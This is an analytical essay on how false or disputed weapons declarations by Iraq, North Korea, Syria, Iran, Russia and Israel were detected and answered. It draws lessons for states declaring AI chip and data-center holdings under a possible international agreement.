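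A commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, warned that President Bush's promise of zero tolerance would oblige the White House to prove the declaration inaccurate, perhaps by revealing how it had collected its intelligence. Exposing any false declaration can raise this problem, because an intelligence agency may be sure that the declaration is false but unwilling to reveal how it knows.

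Before they left on March 18, inspectors carried out more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites and found no chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear program. In the draft of the second resolution, which CBS News published, the Council would have noted that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions". The Council never voted on the draft, so it never made that finding.

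### The dispute over paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the breach clause, covers "false statements or omissions in the declarations" that Iraq submitted "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with" the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out. These "shall constitute a further material breach" and "will be reported to the Council for assessment" under paragraphs 11 and 12. Paragraph 11 directs the chief inspectors to report any interference or failure to disarm, and paragraph 12 commits the Council to meet at once to "consider the situation".

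The first disagreement was over whether the word "and" joined two conditions that must both hold. If it did, Iraq could lie in its declaration without committing a further material breach, so long as it cooperated with the inspectors. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected this reading in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion for the vice president's lawyer dated December 7, the day Iraq handed over the declaration. The office cited American courts that had read "and" as "or" when the context required it. It also argued that requiring both conditions led to absurd results, because Iraq could submit an honest declaration, then attack the inspectors, and still not be in further breach.

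The office's conclusion is plausible as ordinary English. If a law says that theft and fraud are crimes, a person who commits only one of them is still a criminal. But the argument from absurdity is weaker than it looks, since paragraph 11 would have required the inspectors to report an attack on them anyway. The office also relied on a sentence in the UN press release that said "any false statement or omission" would be a further material breach, and attributed it to the Security Council. The press release ends with a notice that it is not an official record.

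Britain had co-sponsored the resolution with the United States, but its foreign secretary, Jack Straw, seemed to read the clause differently. On December 18 he told reporters that Iraq would have to impede the inspectors before anyone could find it in material breach, according to PBS NewsHour's *Chief Inspector Says Gaps Remain in Iraq Weapons Report* (2002). A day later Britain's ambassador to the UN, Jeremy Greenstock, said that Iraq had failed to comply with paragraph 4.

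The Justice Department's lawyers had not seen the declaration, and nobody had asked them what would count as a false statement or an omission, which was arguably the harder question. Paragraph 4 does not require an omission to be large or deliberate, so on their reading, accidentally leaving one laboratory out of the 12,000 pages might have been enough.

The second disagreement was about who should decide whether Iraq was in material breach. The Office of Legal Counsel had already advised that the US president could decide this himself. Other members of the Council had voted on a different understanding. France expected the Council to meet and choose a course of action, Mexico insisted that force would need the Council's explicit authorization, and China and Russia stressed that only the two inspectorates could report violations. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, assured them that the resolution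 contained no "hidden triggers", but added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution did not stop a member from enforcing UN resolutions itself. A late Security Council draft referred to "paragraph 11 or 12" and the final version to "11 and 12", so diplomats were evidently still adjusting the clause near the end of the negotiations.

In London this question went to Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* traces how his advice changed. When Straw summarized the resolution in November 2002 as "Comply or else", Goldsmith answered that "the question was who was to decide the 'or else'". He initially thought only the Security Council could. Straw objected that the Council could have written that into the text but had not, because France and Russia had agreed to leave it open.

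The legal argument for war relied on Resolution 678, in which the Council authorized force against Iraq over Kuwait in 1990. On this argument, the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended the authorization, so a serious violation of Iraq's disarmament obligations could revive it. In his formal advice of March 7, 2003, Goldsmith concluded that there was "a reasonable case" that Resolution 1441 could revive the authorization without a further resolution, though getting one would be the safest course. He also warned that a court might well find that its paragraphs 4 and 12 required another decision by the Council.

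Much depended on how the words "for assessment" were read. They could mean that Iraq was not in breach until the Council decided it was, or only that the Council had to hold a discussion, after which each government could draw its own conclusion.

On March 13 Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without a second resolution. Someone still had to find that Iraq had violated paragraph 4, a decision he had at first thought only the Security Council could make. His office wrote to the prime minister's office the next day that this was a judgment for the prime minister, Tony Blair, and asked for confirmation. Blair's office replied a day later that it was his "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further material breach because of "false statements or omissions" in its declarations and its failure to cooperate. The reply misquoted paragraph 4, replacing "implementation"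 of the resolution with "interpretation". One of the governments preparing to invade had therefore made the finding itself, in an exchange of two letters. The Inquiry concluded that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice.

### The central denial was true

After the invasion, the American and British governments sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,200 specialists, to look for the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. It could go anywhere in the occupied country and found no stockpiles. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), which excerpts the group's final report, notes that the group confirmed Blix's assessment of February 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq still had banned weapons or significant programs to make them. Powell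 had called Iraq's denial of any such programs the most brazen part of the declaration.

Other parts of the declaration were less reliable. The group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of programs, including a secret network of laboratories. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to declare peaceful biological and chemical work as well as weapons, so it probably should have declared these laboratories whatever they were for. Blix had also noticed that the declaration left out a table of bacterial growth media imports that Iraq had given the UN in 1999. He had some information suggesting that Iraq's account of making and destroying anthrax might be inaccurate.

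But Blix told the Council that in most of the open cases, no information contradicted Iraq's account. The account lacked supporting evidence. For example, Iraq had declared that 550 shells filled with mustard gas were lost after the Gulf War and that it had destroyed 50 missile warheads which nobody had recovered, and either statement could have been true.

A missing record of Iraq's anthrax led to an accusation that it had a stockpile. Iraq had declared that it once produced 8,500 liters and had destroyed all of it. The UN's first inspectorate, UNSCOM, calculated that Iraq could have made about three times as much, and had evidence that it destroyed only some. Blix concluded only that some anthrax might remain. Powell first said that Iraq "could have produced" 26,000 liters, but two sentences later he treated that estimate as an amount Iraq possessed, complaining that the declaration was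 "silent on this stockpile".

This could easily happen with chips. If the invented state had scrapped the 200,000 H100-equivalents that were in the sales records but not on its list, and had not kept their serial numbers, its honest list would leave the same gap as a list that omitted a hidden data center.

One dispute concerned where in the declaration a fact had to appear. Powell complained that Iraq had not given adequate information about its attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq had told inspectors in November that the tubes were for 81-millimeter rockets. The IAEA found no mention of the purchases in the nuclear section, but understood that Iraq had covered them in the section on missiles. A reader would consider this an omission only if they thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which was itself in dispute.

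The British Joint Intelligence Committee's *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), approved on December 18, concluded that the new material did not change British assessments of Iraq's programs. The committee also faulted Iraq for making no attempt to answer the dossier the British government had published that September. It was checking the declaration against its own beliefs about Iraq's weapons, which were wrong on the main point.

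### Thirteen missile tests

Iraq itself reported the clearest violation to emerge from its declarations. It told inspectors that its Al Samoud missile had flown beyond the permitted 150 kilometers in 13 tests, with the longest flight reaching 183 kilometers.

According to Blix's briefing, Iraq disclosed the test results in the latest update to its semiannual monitoring declarations, although people sometimes credit the December declaration. Resolution 1441 required both. In the December declaration, Iraq described the missile's development. Iraq also appeared to have kept converting parts from imported surface-to-air missiles, even though UNSCOM had told it in 1994 and 1997 that this was not allowed.

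According to Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, inspectors then began dismantling the Al Samoud 2, a version of this missile, because it exceeded the limit by about 30 kilometers. Iraq's own figures were enough to put the missile over the limit, but they may not have been the only reason for dismantling it, because UNSCOM had had doubts about the design for years.

The case was simple because the Council had set a limit of 150 kilometres and Iraq had reported a range of 183. Nobody needed secret intelligence, or a theory about why Iraq had built the missile, to identify the violation. An AI agreement with a fixed limit on cluster size could work the same way if a state declared a cluster above the limit. The episode shows that an honest declaration can hurt the state that makes it, since Iraq had to give up missiles while the United States was preparing to attack it. It isn't evidence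 that declarations help to catch liars, because Iraq had admitted the violation.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had so little evidence for its denial because of decisions it had made in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has studied these decisions using captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), further revelations made it unlikely that the UN would lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place, and Iraq never found a good answer to how much it should reveal.

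In a later lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described how the problem began. Iraq's weapons scientists advised telling the UN everything because they did not think they could hide programs with thousands of employees. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what outsiders already knew. Within months, inspectors had photographed trucks carrying away equipment that could only have been for a nuclear weapons program. Iraq denied having such a program, then admitted it a few days later. American officials came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

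Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons that the inspectors had not found, and some biological ones. It secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. Officials later said they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons nobody knew about. The CIA concluded in a retrospective study, which Pauly quotes, that Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have proved what it had done. As a result, Iraq could truthfully say in 2002 that it no longer had these weapons, but could not prove it.

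By 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons program, and Saddam's advisers argued about whether to confess. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and end the matter. Kamel replied that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its declarations about chemical ones, so one admission would reopen all the files. They compromised by admitting that Iraq had produced large quantities of biological agents and implausibly denying that it had ever put them into weapons.

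Kamel fled to Jordan that August. The government did not know what he would reveal, so it left boxes of documents from the weapons programs in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. In a later study, the CIA judged this to be a genuine attempt to come clean, but concluded that the new details had strengthened Western governments' view of Iraq as "a successful and efficient deceiver".

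In early 2002, officials in Baghdad considered answering American and British accusations by publishing Iraq's earlier declarations in newspapers. Braut-Hegghammer found in the records that they decided against it because they worried about exposing former suppliers, revealing military details of their missiles and violating non-proliferation treaties by publishing weapons information. Nobody raised the risk of revealing an active program, because Iraq didn't have one.

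Even orders to cooperate did not always work. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to give inspectors what they wanted, and some employees hid valuable documents in their gardens, a few hoping to profit later. Similarly, a false register under an AI agreement would not necessarily mean that the head of government lied, because a ministry or company may have kept its chips off the list without telling anyone.

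Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account places too much of the blame on Iraq. In his view a threat works only if its target believes that complying will end the punishment, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said she did not agree with lifting sanctions even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A year later Congress made it US policy to support removing Saddam. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors in 2002.

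The two accounts fit together fairly well. Iraq's early lies gave others a reason to distrust its later admissions, and the United States gave Iraq little reason to make them. In the payoff model, a penalty for lying deters a state only if telling the truth avoids the penalty. A state that left some chips off its first register would be in a similar position, and might well keep lying if the other parties treated every correction as an admission of guilt.

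### Iran and other reasons for secrecy

A popular explanation is that Saddam gave up his weapons but wanted Iran to think he might still have some, a strategy of deterrence by doubt that Baliga and Sjöström modeled.

Saddam certainly feared Iran. The Iraq Survey Group, quoted in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), reported that all senior Iraqi officials considered Iran their principal enemy in the region. But there is little evidence that this fear led to a deliberate policy of ambiguity. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) traces that idea partly to Saddam's interrogation by the FBI. After weeks of questioning, Saddam mentioned that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and his interrogator took this as the explanation. An Iraqi general then supplied the phrase "deterrence by doubt", but later withdrew the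 claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him.

Historians have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, according to Helfont. In one private meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He would have had little reason to mislead them if the bluff was aimed at Tehran. Braut-Hegghammer also rejects the idea of calculated ambiguity, and Pauly found no new evidence for it.

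The political scientist David Lake takes the other side. Writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, he accepted that it is hard to prove a negative, but argued that Saddam did not even try and instead deliberately obscured what he was doing. UN inspectors had suggested in 1992, long before the FBI interrogation, that Iraq did not want to look disarmed and weak to its neighbors, particularly Iran. Lake's description fits Iraq's behavior in 1991 quite well, but it is much harder to reconcile with late 2002, when Saddam readmitted the inspectors and Iraqi officials, as Blix remembered it, searched almost frantically for evidence to give them.

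Saddam had other reasons for secrecy besides Iran. He had assigned the original deception to the Special Security Organization, which protected him from coups. Explaining the deception fully would have meant opening that agency to inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow him and had spies in the inspectorate. Iraq had also tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked about the Nuremberg trials when they discussed what to disclose.

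None of this required anyone to believe that Iraq still had weapons, but to outsiders, a government hiding details about its bodyguards looks much like one hiding weapons. Similarly, a state might leave a data center off its AI register because an intelligence service uses it to break codes, and other governments could not easily tell whether it was secretly being used to train a powerful model.

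Iraq had denied for years that it had any weapons, so its position in 2002 was not strictly one of strategic ambiguity. Doubt about these denials came from its earlier lies and missing records.

### How much weight the case can bear

The declaration did change Iraq's legal position. Before December 2002, other governments faced a long history of denials, admissions and unanswered questions. The declaration gave them a formal claim, made by a fixed date, under a clause that set consequences if the claim was false. The Justice Department's opinion, the draft second resolution and Blair's letter all rely on that clause. If inspectors had then found a warehouse of recently made nerve gas, Iraq could hardly have explained it as a misunderstanding.

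There was no warehouse, and the evidence the United States did present was wrong. In February 2003 Powell showed the Council intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before an inspection, and he took them as proof of a cover-up. According to Helfont, Iraqi records later showed that officials had feared traces of a long-defunct program would set off a false alarm. Powell's presentation did not convince France, China or Russia, which wanted inspections to continue.

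Iraq's accusers believed they had exposed a lie, but they were wrong about the main claim. An honest state that signs a specific declaration therefore takes a risk that a silent one avoids, because others may mistake poor records or an innocent message for proof that it lied. Those who favor declarations tend to think of exposure only as the discovery of a real lie. The risk to an honest state is greatest when the governments judging its declaration have already made up their minds.

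The United States had probably decided to invade before Iraq submitted its declaration. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told a colleague in July 2002 that President Bush had already made up his mind about Iraq, and in March 2003 Bush said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. Pauly, who reports both remarks, concludes that Saddam could have done nothing to prevent the invasion. A complete and well-documented declaration might have lost the United States some allies, but it probably would not have stopped the war.

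Iraq is poor evidence on whether declarations deter cheating, because by 2002 it had no stockpile left for a declaration to expose. It had destroyed its weapons more than a decade earlier, under pressure from sanctions and the threat of force. The case is better evidence about what happens after an accusation. The Council had agreed on the clause unanimously, but its members still disagreed about what it meant, who should apply it and whether the evidence was good enough.

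Those disagreements would probably be sharper over AI chips, because the accused might be the United States or China, each of which can veto a Security Council resolution. Neither would need to fear an invasion over a false register. The other parties would have to rely on much weaker penalties and agree among themselves before imposing them.

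## Comparing cases: declarations that were disproved, doubted or never made

Iraq's main claim was true, so its declaration cannot show what happens when a state lies about its weapons and others find out. North Korea and Syria submitted false declarations, and inspectors discovered this. Iran left nuclear material off its declarations, Russia kept declaring its warheads after American inspectors had stopped visiting, and Israel has never declared whether it has nuclear weapons. These five cases can be compared by what the state claimed, what contradicted the claim and after how long, whether other governments accepted that there had been a breach, and what followed.

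### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. North Korea's agreement with the agency came into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, part of the agency's official history. North Korea's initial report, submitted on May 4, listed several plants that the IAEA had not officially known about, including two large unfinished reactors and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

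North Korea declared that it had extracted about 100 grams of plutonium there, in a single operation in the spring of 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. That is too little for even a crude bomb. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that by July 1992, two months after the declaration, the results no longer matched North Korea's account.

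*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) explains how the analysis dated the plutonium. Inspectors had wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians handled freshly purified plutonium. One form, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of a little over 14 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. There is about 5% as much americium as plutonium-241 after one year, about 10% after two and about 16% after three. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in 1990, all the samples should have given the same date, but they pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

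The plutonium and the waste also contained different shares of plutonium-240. If both had come from the same fuel rods, their proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241 should have matched, so North Korea had probably processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

The plutonium that North Korea showed the inspectors was real, but North Korea had also stated when it made the 100 grams, in how many operations and from which fuel. Inspectors could check each of those claims against the samples. To lie successfully, North Korea would have needed waste that matched its false figure, and waste with the right isotopes is hard to fake. If it had declared only that it had experimented with small amounts of plutonium over several years, the same samples would not have contradicted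 the declaration.

The IAEA said the analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. The amount was at most a few tens of grams if North Korea had processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if the fuel came from its larger reactor. Albright thought North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates could be too high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had got mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few of the discrepancies, though not the measurements from the sealed boxes.

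Examining more waste might have settled the matter. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two waste stores near the plant, both recently camouflaged. One was a building that had two stories in early photographs but only one in later ones, because somebody had piled earth around the lower floor. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992 and noticed no basement. North Korea refused to let them back in, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. On February 9, 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection, which can include places a state has not listed. The agency's board backed him on February 25. On March 12, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

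The board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1 because it had refused to admit inspectors, which left the IAEA unable to verify that no material had gone into weapons. The board did not find that the declaration was false. The refusal was open, so nobody had to prove a lie or agree on what counted as an omission, and the board avoided the kind of argument that the Security Council later had over Iraq. The false figures still mattered because they gave the inspectors a reason to ask for access.

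The penalties were mild. According to Fischer, the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the history of the fuel. The IAEA's board then cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea quit the agency. The United States proposed UN sanctions, but China and Japan were reluctant, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war.

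Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium program, and a consortium led by the United States would supply two power reactors costing about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. Fischer concludes that the United States had decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, but could not accept further production.

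That may have been the best choice available, but it offered a state caught making a false declaration a large reward for stopping. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It later declared 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, and Albright's institute doubted that figure too, Global Security Newswire reported. North Korea said it had used 2 kilograms in the 2006 test, while the institute estimated 5.

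### Syria's seventeen amendments

Before 2013, Syria had told a UN committee that it had no chemical weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Under threat of American airstrikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and submitted its initial declaration on October 23, according to the OPCW (2023), which oversees the convention.

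Other governments were fairly satisfied at first. A Canadian official told members of parliament that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had all assessed the declaration as "pretty accurate", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The declaration also did a lot of good, since by September 2014 an international mission had removed all the chemical weapons Syria had initially declared, and they were then destroyed abroad.

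By that month, Syria had already amended its declaration four times (Reuters, *UN cites concerns over possible gaps in Syria's declared chemical arms*, 2014). By March 2021 it had made 17 amendments, always in line with what inspectors had found, according to the OPCW (2021). The additions included five chemical warfare agents and several thousand large munitions. American officials had seen the same "cheat and retreat" pattern in Iraq.

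Honest states make mistakes, so they need to be able to amend a declaration. The same right let Syria lie with little immediate penalty, because each time inspectors caught an omission, it could correct the list and carry on.

The attacks of 2017 were harder to explain away, because Syrian jets dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun more than two years after the last declared weapons had left the country. By 2024, investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks to Syrian forces. Arias (2024) said in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*, "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed". Syria had either kept some weapons off its list or made new ones, and both would violate the convention.

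In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where the weapons used at Ltamenah came from, list any it still had, and resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this. On April 21, 2021, seven and a half years after the declaration, the member states suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote, which they had never done to any country before. Supporters of the suspension hoped it would make Syria more cooperative, but the government became less so, according to *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

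President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors returned to Syria the following March. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). OPCW staff had identified 26 problems with the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in February 2026.

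In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The bombs were of the type dropped in 2017 and the rockets of the type fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). The match with Ghouta suggests Syria already had some of these weapons, or at least the design, when it signed its declaration. Physical proof emerged more than twelve years after the declaration, and only after the government had been overthrown.

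The member states then rewarded Syria's openness. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights only after completing everything demanded of it in 2020. In November 2025 the member states let the executive council consider "any progress made" instead, and the council restored Syria's vote on July 9, 2026, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria's new leaders had reason to think that honesty would bring relief, while Iraq in the 1990s had little, but it also helped the new leaders that the crimes they were disclosing were a previous government's.

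Syria has since begun destroying chemical munitions. In August, inspectors verified that it had destroyed 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). A UN official noted that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*). The state news agency reported in October that the government had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026), and in November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

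Even a cooperative government may never produce a complete list. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a local scrapyard. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a 100% accurate declaration, which he blamed partly on Israeli airstrikes and the regional war.

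### Iran: the finding and the attack

Iran had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, so any found at an undeclared site would contradict its declarations. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of an Iranian archive about past work on nuclear weapons. From 2019 inspectors took samples at several sites Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium. Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had probably belonged to an organized secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12 its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance.

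Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel's attack wasn't simply a penalty for a false declaration, because its leaders had decided to strike months before the board's vote. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to strike in April. A two-month deadline that President Trump had set for a nuclear deal had also just expired. The vote may have made the attack easier to defend diplomatically.

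Iran's declared uranium was a greater worry than its undeclared uranium. Iran had declared to the IAEA more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is a short step from weapons grade. The bombs fell mostly on declared facilities, not on the old sites where inspectors had found traces of undeclared uranium. Declaring the facilities had not protected them, although the declarations were probably not needed for targeting, because foreign intelligence services already knew where the facilities were.

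After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of the enriched uranium. Other governments therefore knew less about Iran's nuclear material than they had before the finding.

### New START without inspectors

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year the two sides exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Since the hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would pick, a false figure for any of them was risky.

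Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but the two governments kept exchanging figures. For almost three years, each relied on declarations that nobody was checking on site.

The US State Department had to report every year on whether Russia was complying. It certified that Russia was complying in 2020 and 2021, although there were no inspections in 2021. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not let inspectors return for the time being. In its January 2023 report, the department found that Russia had violated its duty to allow inspections. It could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, though it thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year.

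Part of the problem was that Russia's declared number was just below the limit, where an unchecked figure can be useless. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so a single extra warhead on each of two missiles would have put it over. The United States had declared 1,420, so it would have had to hide more than 130 deployed warheads to exceed the limit. An unchecked figure that far below the limit can be good enough.

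This is the most encouraging of the five cases for supporters of declarations, but the conditions were more favorable than they would be for AI chips. The figures came after nine years of inspections, and both countries had satellites that could count silos and submarines. American officials only had to judge whether Russia's forces had changed much since the last inspection. The first declaration of AI chips would have no earlier inspections to build on.

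In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to respect its limits. The exchange of figures also ended, so the United States had no numbers to check that promise against. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept a formal extension and called for a new treaty instead. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

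### Israel, which declared nothing

Mordechai Vanunu had worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. In October 1986, London's *Sunday Times* published his description and photographs of a plutonium plant there. Experts who studied them estimated that Israel could have built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Israeli agents had abducted Vanunu in Rome before the article appeared, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

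Israel itself faced very few consequences. It had not joined the NPT, so having the weapons did not violate the treaty, and American aid continued. Israel's standard statement was, and still is, that it will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Israeli diplomats had told American officials in the 1960s that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. Under that definition, even photographs of bomb components could not disprove the statement.

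The cases of North Korea and Israel don't clearly show that a false declaration does a state more harm than silence, because the two had different relationships with the United States. North Korea, an enemy, faced a crisis when its declaration was disproved, though the plutonium in question might have been only a few grams. Israel, a close ally, declared nothing and faced almost no crisis over a whole nuclear arsenal. The United States might have protected Israel even if it had signed a false declaration.

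A smaller episode partly avoids this problem because it involves the same country and the same disclosures. In 1959 Norway sold Israel about 20 tons of heavy water, which certain reactors use to make plutonium. In return, Israel promised to use it peacefully and gave Norway the right to inspect it. After Vanunu's disclosures, Norway asked to inspect the heavy water. Israel refused, and in 1990 it agreed to sell about half of it back. The penalty was minor, but it arose where Israel had made a specific promise to a particular government.

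### "After detection, what?"

In January 1961, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the main objection to relying on exposure. Writing about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, he thought people were paying too much attention to detecting violations and too little to what would happen next. Roberts (2001) quotes and reassesses his argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

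Iklé gave reasons why a cheater might expect governments not to respond, though he did not say that they never do. The injured country may not want to put its other policies at risk. People around the world soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions are hard to keep up, and they work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

Iklé also distinguished responses that only restore the earlier military balance from those that leave the cheater worse off. If the injured country only restores the balance, the cheater's attitude is "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the payoff model, the penalty then equals the gain. A state that gains 10 by hiding chips and loses 10 if exposed comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 100%. To deter it, other states must be willing to make what he called a "double sacrifice", accepting both higher military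 spending and the danger of a faster arms race.

The cases of North Korea and Syria support his view. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, and it still negotiated a deal worth billions. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons, used them in a civil war and lost its vote in an organization it was already obstructing. The United States launched airstrikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks, not to the false declaration. Iran suffered far more than either country, mainly for reasons other than its undeclared uranium. After Russia refused inspections, the United States eventually withheld its own data, which restored the balance but did nothing more.

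Some evidence points the other way. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in bringing its leaders to a deal. The Security Council had not imposed any by then, so much of the effect must have come from the threat of sanctions. Roberts also points out that Iklé did not foresee the growth of permanent bodies that investigate violations, such as the OPCW.

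A clearer success came from a dispute over a Soviet radar, one of four violations that Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) study in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defense did not allow one. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviet government dismantle the radar, and eventually got its way. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but add that the Soviet Union might have resisted more if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power. The likelihood of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union, which had expected a response it could tolerate.

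Koch and colleagues' other cases are German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. In all three, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other countries cared about stopping it. The radar dispute was also the only purely bilateral case, and they think America's allies would probably have given up sooner. Roberts makes a related point about treaties with many members: Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea, and East Asian states did little about Iraq, because the cheating did not threaten them.

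An AI agreement led by the United States and China might do better in this respect. Each would see the other's hidden chips as a direct threat, which would give it a strong reason to respond. But the obvious response would be to build up its own compute, and Iklé thought that restorative measures of this kind deterred little. The buildup would hurt the cheater only if an open race left it worse off than staying within the limits.

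A public accusation can also make a violation harder to fix. The United States and Russia accused each other of violating the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise such concerns early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public. A government that has been publicly called a liar may find it very hard to back down, which is a problem for supporters of declarations, who count on a lie being obvious to everyone.

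### Lies that nobody has found

All of these cases are known because something was revealed. A state that lied successfully would be recorded as having complied, so exposed lies alone cannot show how often lying is detected.

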